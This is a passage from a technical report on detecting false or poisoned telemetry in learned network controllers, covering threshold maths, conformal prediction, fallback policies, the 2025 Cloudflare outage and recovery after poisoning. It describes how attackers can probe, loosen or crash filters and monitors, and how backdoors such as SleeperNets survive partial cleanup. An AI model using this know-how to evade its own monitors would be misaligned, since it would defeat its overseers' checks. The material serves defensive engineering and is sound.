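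Larger systems need higher thresholds because they run more tests, and each test can raise a false alert. The orbital study considers 100,000 channels, each tested once a second. Limiting false alerts from chance alone to one every ten days requires a threshold of about 6.8 standard deviations. That threshold would catch a shift of 3 standard deviations in only about one reading in 13,000. The study therefore recommends adding rules that look for persistent changes.

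### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that an item is corrupted, given its score. Rejecting the item is a mistake if it is good, so the average cost of rejecting is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>reject</sub>. Accepting it is a mistake if it is corrupted, so the average cost of accepting is *pC*<sub>miss</sub>. Rejection is cheaper when *pC*<sub>miss</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>reject</sub>, which rearranges to

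*p* > *C*<sub>reject</sub> / (*C*<sub>reject</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>).

If accepting a poisoned item does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the filter should reject any item with more than a 1/21 (about 4.8%) chance of being poisoned. That includes items that are 95% likely to be good. If rejecting a good item does four times as much harm as accepting a poisoned one, the limit is 80%.

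The operator has to convert a residual into a probability of corruption before comparing it with the 1/21 limit. The odds that an item is corrupted equal the odds before its residual was known, multiplied by how many times more common that residual is among corrupted items than among good ones. If one item in 10,000 is corrupted, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The limit corresponds to odds of 1 to 20, so the residual must be about 500 times more common among corrupted items to reach it.

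In the bell-curve example, where the filter rejects only high residuals, this happens at a threshold of 3.57. The filter rejects 0.018% of good readings and detects 28% of corrupted ones. If the operator learns of an intrusion and estimates that one item in 100 is corrupted, a factor of five is enough. The threshold falls to 2.03, which raises the false rejection rate to 2.1% and the detection rate to 83%.

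The right threshold depends heavily on how often unknown attacks occur, which nobody knows. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes that a cost calculation may require an estimate of this frequency, and an attacker can change the frequency quickly. An operator could calculate the threshold for several assumed frequencies and have a stricter setting ready for a suspected intrusion.

The harm from mistakes is also uncertain. A lost throughput report may matter little if another arrives a second later, but fifty lost in a row could cause a bad handover. The rule treats each item separately, so it works best when mistakes are isolated.

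### From rates to daily counts

The LSTM detector that Alimohammadi and colleagues built for O-RAN had a false rejection rate of about 0.01%. If 500 phones each report once a second, it would make one false rejection every 20 seconds, or 4,320 a day. (The team measured the rate with 50 phones, so this assumes that it stays the same with 500.) A route controller that decides every five minutes makes only 288 decisions a day, so a false rejection rate of 1% gives about three a day. The LSTM detector's rate is 100 times lower, but it makes 1,500 times as many false rejections. However, each of them affects one phone for about a second, while rejecting one of the route controller's demand matrices affects the whole network.

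The share of flagged records that are corrupted depends on how common corruption is. If one record in 10,000 is corrupted, the 43.2 million records in a day include 4,320 corrupted ones. The filter catches 98.29% of them, or 4,246, but also rejects about 4,320 good records, so only about half of the flagged records are corrupted. If one record in 100,000 is corrupted, the share drops to 9%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate needs to be.

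In *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), detectors of denial-of-service floods made 340 decisions a second, with each threshold set to meet a "budget", the highest false alarm rate allowed. The choice of budget mattered far more than the choice of model. On one public data set, a 1% budget led to about 7,400 false alerts an hour, and only 14% of alerts were correct when one traffic flow in 1,000 was an attack. A 0.1% budget cut the false alerts to 313 an hour, and the detectors still missed only 0.11% of attacks. On a second data set, the 0.1% budget led to 1,512 false alerts an hour, slightly more than the budget allowed.

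False alerts are less of a problem when someone can dismiss them quickly. In *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026), network engineers accepted some false positives if they were easy to inspect. But nobody can inspect 4,320 rejected phone records a day in time for the controller to use them, so it has to act without them.

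### Where false rejections fall

An average false rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. If 980 of 1,000 phones are familiar models with a rate of 0.1% and the other 20 are a new model with a rate of 5%, the average is only 0.2%, but the new phones account for about half of all false rejections. *Privacy-Preserving Intent Fulfilment and Assurance for 6G RAN* (2026) reports a similar effect from applying one threshold to several categories of data. The overall rate met the target, but the rates for categories with more variable data were well above it.

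False rejections also cluster in time. *SkyNet* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that thorough monitoring of Alibaba's cloud network produces floods of alerts during severe failures. A flash crowd, a sudden surge of visitors to a website, can look just like an attack. Severe failures and flash crowds are rare, and most filters treat rare values as suspicious, so a strict filter removes data when the controller most needs it.

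If the same filter cleans the training data, the next model will handle these events worse. Suppose a link had delays of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 ms during five overloads, an average of 50 ms. A filter with a limit of 50 ms removes the last two, which lowers the average to 30 ms. A model trained on the remaining three will underestimate the average delay by 40% and may send more traffic to a link that is already overloaded. If overloads make up 1% of the records, losing 40% of them adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall false rejection rate, so the problem would be easy to miss.

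An operator should measure false rejections separately for overloads, failures, new devices and small groups of users. Extreme records can stay in the training set if an independent measurement confirms them.

### How an attacker can provoke rejections

An attacker who can't get false data past a filter may still do harm by making it reject good data, for example by creating real but unusual conditions. *Filtering DDoS Attacks from Unlabeled Network Traffic Data Using Online Deep Learning* (2020) explains that attackers often disguise floods as flash crowds. If a flood overloads a cell and the filter rejects the accurate reports of the overload, the controller may keep steering phones into that cell.

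An attacker can also corrupt the data that the filter uses for comparison. In simulations, CrossCheck began to reject good demand matrices once more than 4% of routers, or seven in a network of 150, reported no forwarding entries. Krentsel and colleagues consider such a fault easy to detect and recommend skipping validation when it happens. Skipping validation makes sense for a bug, but it would let an attacker who controls seven routers switch off the check and then submit a false demand matrix.

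An attacker can also make the filter too strict by interfering with calibration. If the attacker makes a measurement unusually steady while the operator is collecting reference data, its standard deviation might appear to be 5 instead of 10. A limit of three standard deviations then falls from 30 to 15, and the filter will reject about 13% of good readings once the measurement returns to its normal variation.

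An attacker who provokes a rejection does more damage when the filter's penalties are severe. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest a policy that drops any poisoned record and also blocks the base station that sent it if the value is far from normal, though they tested only the dropping of records. Under this policy, someone who could forge a single absurd record on the E2 link could cut the controller off from all of that base station's good reports. To limit this risk, an operator could require a second source of evidence before blocking a base station, and cap how many the filter can block without a person's approval.

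### Quantiles and conformal prediction

A common way to set a threshold is to score a trusted reference set and take a high quantile of the scores. To reject about 0.1% of good data, the operator chooses the score that only 0.1% of the clean items exceed. This assumes the reference set is clean and resembles future data. With only 1,000 clean items, a threshold at this level depends on just one or two extreme scores.

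Taking the quantile from the data under test is riskier. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), a study of faults in graphics processors, flags the top 1% of scores to compare detectors at equal alert volumes. A filter with this fixed quota would reject at most 1% of the data, even during a large attack.

Conformal prediction adds a correction for the limited number of clean items:

1. Score *n* clean items.
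2. Score the new item, and count the clean items that score at least as high. Call this number *k*.
3. Calculate the *p*-value, (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).
4. Reject the item if the *p*-value is at or below the chosen false rejection rate, α.

If four of 999 clean items score at least as high as the new item, the *p*-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The filter rejects the item if α is 1% but accepts it if α is 0.1%.

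The method assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that no order of the clean items and a new good item is more likely than any other. The new item is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this guarantee on false rejections hardly depends on the scoring model. It would hold even for random scores. The guarantee does not cover detection, however, and a filter with random scores and an α of 1% would catch only 1% of corrupted items.

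With *n* clean items, the *p*-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so a false rejection rate of 0.01% needs at least 9,999 of them. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) used 180 prediction errors to calculate conformal intervals for signal strength, which allows a rate as low as about 0.55%. This method gives an inaccurate predictor a wider interval, so the filter rejects less good data but can also accept more false values.

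The guarantee is also an average over possible reference sets, so the false rejection rate with an operator's one set can be higher than α. With 999 clean items and an α of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the actual rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to choose a stricter cutoff that keeps the rate below a target with a stated probability. If the cutoff is the highest clean score, about 3,000 clean items give 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

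Network measurements are rarely exchangeable, because each one resembles the one before and evening measurements differ from night ones. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the false alarm rate can then exceed α. The possible excess depends on how much the statistics of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with each old one. The paper's method gives more weight to old scores that resemble current conditions. This reduces the mismatch, but the filter then relies on fewer clean items, which raises the lowest false alarm rate it can achieve.

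When readings are correlated, false rejections can come in bursts even if the average rate is correct. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on readings taken every 10 seconds gives about one false alarm every three hours. With correlated data, the same rate could produce eight or nine in a row once a day, leaving the controller without that measurement for nearly a minute and a half.

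### Several flags in a row, and separate thresholds

A filter can wait for several suspicious readings in a row before it rejects anything. If it flags 1% of good readings independently, the chance that a given three consecutive good readings are all flagged is one in a million. But if each false flag has a 70% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49%, which is 4,900 times as high. Waiting for three flags also delays detection and misses any attack that lasts only one or two readings.

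Setting separate thresholds for different contexts, such as busy hours and quiet nights, can spread false rejections more evenly across them. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) uses percentiles of past data to guide a model that predicts suitable thresholds. It notes that the earlier telecom alarm studies it reviews never considered what the threshold should have been.

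Each context needs its own clean data, so with 20 contexts and a false rejection rate of 0.01%, conformal prediction needs about 200,000 clean items in total. The operator must also be able to trust the information that identifies the context. If the filter allows higher loads during a football match, an attacker who can alter the events calendar can trigger the looser threshold on any evening. Finer contexts don't remove correlation, because all the readings from one match may be unusual in the same way.

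### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some filters raise the threshold after each alarm and lower it slightly after each quiet reading. In Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, the update is

*q*<sub>new</sub> = *q* + η(*e* − α),

where *q* is the threshold, *e* is 1 if the reading caused an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. As long as the threshold stays within some bounded range, the long-run alarm rate approaches α, even with correlated or hostile data. No clean reference set is needed.

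The filter achieves this by adapting to lasting errors. Atarmla proves that a lasting false shift of size δ causes only about δ/η extra alarms, however long it continues. With η = 0.05 and a shift of 1, that is about 20 extra alarms, after which the alarm rate returns to normal even though the false data continues.

A slow attack is harder to notice. If the error grows by *c* per reading, the alarm rate rises by *c*/η. For α = 1% and growth of 0.00005 per reading, the rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. At one reading a second, the error reaches 1 after about five and a half hours. By then the attack has caused 20 alarms in addition to the 200 that would have occurred without it.

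An attacker can also loosen the threshold by provoking alarms. With the same settings, 20 alarms raise the threshold by about 1, and it comes back down only after nearly 2,000 readings without an alarm.

Atarmla also proves a limit on any filter that works from a single stream of readings. If the filter must accept real changes of up to a certain rate in either direction, it can't reliably detect false changes of up to twice that rate. For example, suppose a cell's throughput can really rise or fall by up to 1 Mbps an hour. If it is falling at that rate and an attacker adds 2 Mbps an hour to the readings, they show a rise of 1 Mbps an hour, which the filter must accept. Detecting the attack would require an independent measurement.

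### How much testing is enough

If a filter has a false rejection rate of *p*, the chance that *n* independent good items all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance is below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. So if a test on *n* good items produces no false rejections, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 good items with no false rejections.

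CrossCheck's four-week trial had no false rejections. Krentsel and colleagues don't state how often it made a decision. If it made one every five minutes, the trial had 8,064 decisions, and the upper limit on the false rejection rate is about 0.04%, or about one every nine days. With a decision every 15 minutes, the limit would be 0.11%. Consecutive demand matrices are similar, so the decisions are correlated, which weakens the evidence further. In the extreme case, where all the decisions in a day succeed or fail together, the trial amounts to 28 tests and the limit is about 11%.

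The trial also included one known fault, which CrossCheck caught. A filter that detects only 5% of faults would still catch a single fault one time in 20, so one success rules out very little. To show a detection rate above 98%, a filter would have to catch about 150 independent faults without a miss.

Correlated data needs a different calculation. *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of road traffic, resamples its data in blocks of neighbouring places and times, which preserves the correlation within each block. Recalculating the error rate on many such samples shows how much it could vary. An operator could resample whole days of telemetry in the same way.

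Wrong labels can distort very low error rates. *Peek Inside the Closed World* (2019) examined 2,556 apparent false positives from detectors of attacks on cloud services and found that 95.7% were real attacks that the data set had labelled as harmless. Only 28 were likely to be real mistakes. Missed faults are harder to count, because a fault that nobody notices never gets a label. *Skyline*, a system that monitors internet connections for a cloud provider, found over 2,000 incidents in 2025 and reports a very high detection rate, but that rate covers only confirmed problems.

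### Testing on the real network and against a real opponent

Error rates measured on one data set may not hold on another. *Adaptive Artificial Immune Networks for Mitigating DoS flooding Attacks* (2024) reports a false positive rate of 1.91% on an old public data set and 8.3% on traffic from a university network. The old data was more uniform, so good traffic was less likely to look unusual.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) applied the same kinds of tampering to data from a simulated chemical process and a real sodium-cooling facility. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, classical detectors caught every case of six of the seven kinds of tampering in the simulation. Detection rates fell on the real data, more for some detectors than others, and neural networks did worst. The detectors ranked broadly the same in both settings, so a simulation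 may help an operator choose a filter, but the operator still has to set and test the threshold on their own network.

The operator should also measure how the filter affects the network, for example by replaying recorded traffic in a simulator with several thresholds and comparing congestion, dropped calls and throughput. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* nearly doubled the width of the prediction interval in a simulated O-RAN network, and throughput, energy use and the number of signal-strength violations changed by only a few per cent. A large change in strictness may therefore have little effect on the network, although even a few false rejections could do serious harm if they happen during handovers.

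The last test should assume that the attacker knows the threshold, because keeping it secret offers limited protection. An attacker who can see whether the filter accepts a reading can keep trying the value halfway between one that passed and one that failed. Ten tries narrow the range that could contain the threshold to about a thousandth of its original width, although the rejected values may alert the operator. Blakely didn't optimise the tampering against the detectors, and acknowledges that an attacker who can query a detector would be stronger.

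The useful measure in this test is the most harm an attacker can do without triggering a rejection. In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 cuts the largest error an attacker can hide by a quarter but rejects more than 40 times as much good data. That may be a poor trade-off unless an error between 3 and 4 is enough to make the controller switch off a busy cell.

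## What the controller does when an input is rejected

When the filter rejects a reading, the controller still has to make a decision. If nobody specifies how it should respond, its behavior will depend on how the software happens to handle missing data. For example, an xApp that always reads the newest record in the shared database will reread the previous record when the filter withholds a new one, and may never check how old it is.

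### The options

| Response | Added delay | Main risk | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | None | The controller has no data, or reuses an old record unknowingly | Isolated rejections, when another report will arrive soon |
| Tag it and pass it on | None | An xApp that ignores the tag acts on false data | Controllers that can give doubtful readings less weight |
| Substitute an estimate | Small | The estimate is wrong when conditions change, or rests on earlier false data | Measurements with a steady trend or a second source |
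| Hold the last accepted value | None | The value goes out of date | Short gaps in slowly changing measurements |
| Freeze the current settings | None | The network changes and the settings don't | Periods when the current settings will stay safe |
| Switch to a fallback policy | One or more decisions | Poorer control, possibly from the same false data | Long gaps, or doubts about the model itself |
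| Block the source | None once triggered | The controller loses the source's good reports too | A confirmed break-in |
| Call a person | Minutes or more | Too slow for the control loop | Repeated rejections, and decisions to block or unblock |

Dropping a rejected record is harmless when each record has little effect on the result. For example, a router's byte counter sometimes restarts from zero, and Krentsel and colleagues' CrossCheck leaves out that interval when it calculates traffic rates. CrossCheck reads each counter every ten seconds, so one missing interval hardly changes an average over several minutes.

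Longer gaps between accepted reports are harder to handle. Suppose a cell is at 60% load, its load is rising by one percentage point per second, and the filter rejects every report for ten seconds. If the filter holds the last accepted value, the controller still reads 60% at the end of the gap, when the true load is 70%. A steering xApp that sends phones to any cell below 65% would keep adding phones for five seconds after the cell passed that limit. The extra phones would also make the load rise faster, which the held value wouldn't show.

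Extrapolating the trend would give 70%, which is correct here. But if the load had levelled off at 63%, the extrapolated value would be seven points too high and the held value only three points too low. If an attacker had already made the rise look like two points a second, the extrapolated value would reach 80%. Freezing the settings would stop the xApp from adding phones to the cell, but also from moving any away, and the cell would be full 30 seconds later.

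A held value is safer if the controller allows a margin of error that grows with the value's age. If the load rarely changes by more than one point a second, a load held at 60% is probably between 50% and 70% after ten seconds. The controller can use the top of that range when it decides whether to add phones or switch the cell off. The time limit for the hold is the largest acceptable error divided by the fastest likely rate of change. At one point a second, if the controller can tolerate an error of three points, the hold should expire after three seconds.

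Holding the last accepted value can also make the filter reject accurate data. If the filter rejects any reading more than five points from that value, it will reject accurate reports when they resume at 70% and keep rejecting them as the load climbs. Adding one point to the limit for each second of the hold would raise it to 15 points after ten seconds. The filter would then accept the true reading, but it would also accept larger false readings than before.

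### A graded policy for O-RAN

The multi-layer framework by Alimohammadi and colleagues separates detection from response, so an operator can change one without touching the other. Their example policy for poisoned telemetry depends on how far a record deviates from normal:

| Deviation | Drop the record | Report to the operator | Block the base station unit that sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | No | No |
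| Moderate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They suggest similar policies for the framework's other checks. If an E2 message matches several attack signatures, the platform carries out the responses listed for each of them. If an xApp fails attestation, the platform always reports it. It may immediately block an xApp that steers traffic, but let one that only reads data continue with restricted rights while someone investigates.

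The team tested only one response to poisoned telemetry, which was to drop the record. They reasoned that the other responses wouldn't affect the detection rate. That is true, but their tests didn't measure how well the network ran without the dropped records. The policy also doesn't specify what an xApp should use in place of a dropped record.

Another weakness of grading by size is that no person sees the small deviations, so a slow attack could cause thousands of unnoticed drops. The operator could count drops as well. A base station serving 17 phones sends about 61,000 reports an hour, and a filter with a false rejection rate of 0.01% would wrongly drop about six of them. If false rejections are independent, 20 drops in an hour would rarely happen by chance and would justify alerting a person. Blocking needs stronger evidence because an attacker can provoke it with one forged record.

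### When the check itself fails or runs late

A check can crash, lose its own data or miss its deadline. The controller must then either act on unchecked data, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed. An attacker who can crash the check can therefore feed false data to a controller that fails open or halt one that fails closed.

The better choice depends on the action. Moving one phone to a neighbouring cell is easy to reverse, so the controller might go ahead without a verdict, while switching off a cell can wait. In a wide-area network, keeping the old routes is usually safe for a few minutes, but after a cable cut they may lead into a dead link.

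Running the check in parallel with the controller's calculation avoids some of these choices. Krentsel and colleagues suggest starting both at the same time on the same inputs. The controller reads the verdict after it finishes calculating but before it changes the live network. If the calculation takes 60 seconds and the check takes 10, the check adds no delay. A learned controller may benefit less, because a trained neural network can often produce its answer in milliseconds and would then have to wait for the check. CrossCheck's shadow run didn't test this arrangement.

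Krentsel and colleagues note that CrossCheck could abstain when too much router data is missing or corrupt. Abstaining reflects the uncertainty better than a forced yes or no, but the operator still has to decide in advance whether the controller should then proceed or stop.

### A size limit without a safe response

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, had a major outage on 18 November 2025 because its software couldn't accept a file. The file lists the features, or traits, that a machine-learned model uses to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and a database query regenerates it every five minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

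At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to return duplicate rows. The traffic-handling software reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software detected the excess, but nobody had written code to handle that error, so it crashed. By 11:28, customers' sites were returning error pages. The limit prevented unbounded memory use, but crashing was far worse than continuing to run with an old file would have been.

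An older version of the software kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. A substitute value can therefore cause harm even if no software crashes, and the operator should choose it by checking how later programs will use it.

The network also failed and recovered repeatedly at first, because only part of the database had the new permissions and each new file could be good or bad. This helped convince engineers, wrongly, that they were under attack. They eventually stopped producing new files, distributed an older one they knew was good, and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but a backlog of login attempts slowed the customer dashboard for about another hour.

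Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies two places where a better response could have prevented most of the harm. The program reading the file could have used validated default settings, and the main software could have let traffic through with a passable classification when the bot module failed. According to a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare now keeps the last known good configuration if possible, and otherwise fails open or closed, whichever is less harmful for that service. It also sends new configurations to a small share of traffic first and automatically reverses them if monitoring shows a problem.

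These measures suit errors with visible effects. A poisoned model that works normally until its trigger appears would pass a gradual rollout and become the "last known good" version. An operator worried about poisoning should also keep versions from before any suspected poisoning.

Calling a person only works if that person can reach the necessary tools, and during the outage Cloudflare's security systems also kept some engineers from theirs. The company has since set up backup access for 18 key services and practised using it in a drill with more than 200 staff.

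### Handing control to a simpler policy

If rejections continue, or the inputs are genuine but unlike anything in the training data, a fallback policy can take over. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality for each four-second piece of video. Their learned controller was Pensieve, trained by reinforcement learning. The fallback was a simple rule based on how much video was waiting to play. They compared three warning signs:

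- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A model trained on normal data checked the average and spread of recent throughput readings.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of the controller, trained from different random starting points, chose different actions.
- **Disagreement about results.** Five models gave different predictions of how well the controller would do from that point.

With the first sign, the system switched to the fallback after three warnings in a row, or about 12 seconds of video. The team set the other thresholds so that all three versions performed equally well on familiar data.

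The experiments used two sets of mobile network recordings and four artificial data sets. When the training and test data came from the same set, Pensieve always beat the simple rule. The versions with a fallback performed between the two, falling short of Pensieve because they sometimes switched unnecessarily. In the 30 combinations where the training and test data came from different sets, Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

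All three warning signs improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results on unfamiliar data. Checking for unfamiliar inputs gave the best results in both the average and the worst case, and took about 0.5 ms per decision. Checking for disagreement about actions gave an average result below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies had learned different but equally good ways of choosing actions, so they disagreed even on familiar data and needed a looser threshold.

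More recent work corrects the learned controller only in particular situations. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, present a system called REGUARD that works in three stages:

1. It searches for realistic network conditions that maximise the controller's regret, the reward of the best available hand-written policy minus the controller's own reward under the same conditions. This excludes outages in which every policy fails.
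2. It compares the two policies step by step to find where the controller was too aggressive or too cautious.
3. It turns these differences into simple rules that adjust the controller's action in risky states and leave it alone otherwise.

One controller in the study, Sage, sets how fast a computer sends data. On a fast link that occasionally lost packets, it slowed down so much that its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a hand-written alternative. In the worst conditions REGUARD found, the performance of three controllers was 43–64% below what was achievable. REGUARD's first set of rules closed 79–85% of that gap without reducing normal performance.

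Both studies varied the network's conditions but kept the measurements accurate. An attacker who sends false readings that look familiar could avoid triggering Rotman and colleagues' warning signs. REGUARD's rules use the same observations as the controller, so false ones could trigger a harmful correction or hide a risky state. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the learned policy's estimate of future reward to decide when to switch between that policy and a fallback. The method provably keeps the fallback's guarantee of reaching its goal, but false inputs could distort the estimate.

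*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) addresses this problem in mobile networks. The usual design pairs an unverified learned policy with a verified fallback and a monitor that switches to the fallback when the network nears the edge of a safe region. Only the fallback and the switching condition need verification, and both are small. But if a cell is at 95% load and an attacker makes it report 60%, a monitor that relies on the report won't switch. The monitor and fallback therefore need some inputs that the attacker can't reach. For traffic steering, the operator could let base stations use their built-in handover rules, which don't need the RIC's database. An attacker who compromised a base station could still interfere with its rules.

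### Preventing rapid switching

A single switching threshold can make the controller alternate rapidly between the learned policy and the fallback. Suppose it uses the fallback whenever a suspicion score exceeds 0.7. If the score alternates between 0.69 and 0.71, the policy changes at every reading, and phones may switch repeatedly between cells as the two policies undo each other's decisions.

*The Irrational Machine*, a 2025 study of automated route planning, recommends two standard remedies for this flipping: hysteresis (separate thresholds for switching in each direction) and a dwell time (a minimum period before the system can switch again). In the example, the fallback could take over above 0.8 and hand back control only when the score has stayed below 0.5 for 60 seconds. The dwell time should delay only the return to the learned controller, so that a new attack can still trigger the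 fallback at once.

*Agentic Open RAN* (2026) applies similar limits to a system in which a language model proposes radio settings. The xApps enforce minimum dwell times and waiting periods for each cell at every control step, whatever the model proposes. If the model doesn't return settings in time, a simple heuristic supplies them.

Leaving settings alone can also steady a network. *ACCoRD* (2026) trained a model to settle conflicts between xApps that requested incompatible changes. In its best run on a medium-sized network, the model rejected all the proposed changes in nearly 64% of conflicts, and the network had far fewer blocked calls and repeated handovers between the same cells than under the comparison methods. The study didn't involve rejected telemetry, and its training heavily penalised service disruptions, which favours caution, but the results suggest that a brief freeze often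 does little harm.

Delaying the return to the learned controller also creates a problem. With a 60-second dwell time, an attacker who provokes one alarm a minute could keep the fallback running indefinitely, so the fallback must be good enough to run for hours. The network will also behave differently under the fallback, so the learned controller's filter may treat accurate telemetry as unfamiliar. Rotman and colleagues give no rule for switching back. An operator could let the learned controller calculate decisions without applying them, and restore it once its inputs agree with independent measurements and its decisions look reasonable.

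### Recovering after the model has learned from poison

When a model has already trained on poisoned data, recovery starts with the records of each data item's origin, which should also list the models trained on it. Suppose the operator retrains every seven days and discovers on day 75 that an intruder took over three base stations on day 40. The last model trained before the takeover dates from day 35. If the takeover might have happened as early as day 33, the operator should go back to the model from day 28.

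The restored model will be several weeks out of date, so the fallback policy may do better until a new model is ready. The operator also has to restore any filter thresholds and reference data that changed during the intrusion, or the filter may accept the same poisoned data again. If the controller uses reinforcement learning, the operator has to restore its replay buffer too.

The next step is to retrain without the suspect data. If 50 base stations supply equal numbers of records, removing everything the three compromised ones have sent since day 40 loses 6% of the data for that period. All the lost records come from three places, so the new model will represent recent conditions there least well. Drive tests or records from similar cells could fill part of the gap.

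A backdoor can survive even if the operator misses only a small share of the poisoned data. If 100 of 1,000 training observations contain a backdoor trigger and the operator finds and removes 90 of them, the other ten make up 1.1% of the remaining data. In tests by Lacava and colleagues, the SleeperNets backdoor still worked reliably at about that share. When records of the data's origin are unclear, removing a whole source or period is safer than picking out individual observations.

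Retraining can take a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed "unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of chosen records from a finished model. One exact method uses Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains a separate model on each part of the data, and retrains only the models whose parts contain suspect records. This saves little computation if each base station's records are scattered across all the parts. Grouping records by base station would limit how many models a bad station affects, but each model would then be trained on data from only a few places.

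Approximate methods adjust the finished model's parameters instead of retraining it, and the evidence that they remove poison is weak. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several of them on image classifiers and language models. They failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found that most methods, including full retraining, work only if the operator has identified most of the manipulated data. One approximate method had limited success when only a small portion was identified. Neither study tested a network controller. Retraining on data that predates the intrusion, or comes from unaffected sources, remains the better-supported choice.

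Whichever method the operator uses, they should test the new model for the behaviour the poison caused. Replaying the suspect inputs through the old and new models, without applying their decisions, shows where the models differ. If investigators have found the trigger, they can add it to clean inputs and check that the new model's decisions stay the same. If they haven't, a backdoor could remain, and the operator should keep tighter limits on what the model may change.
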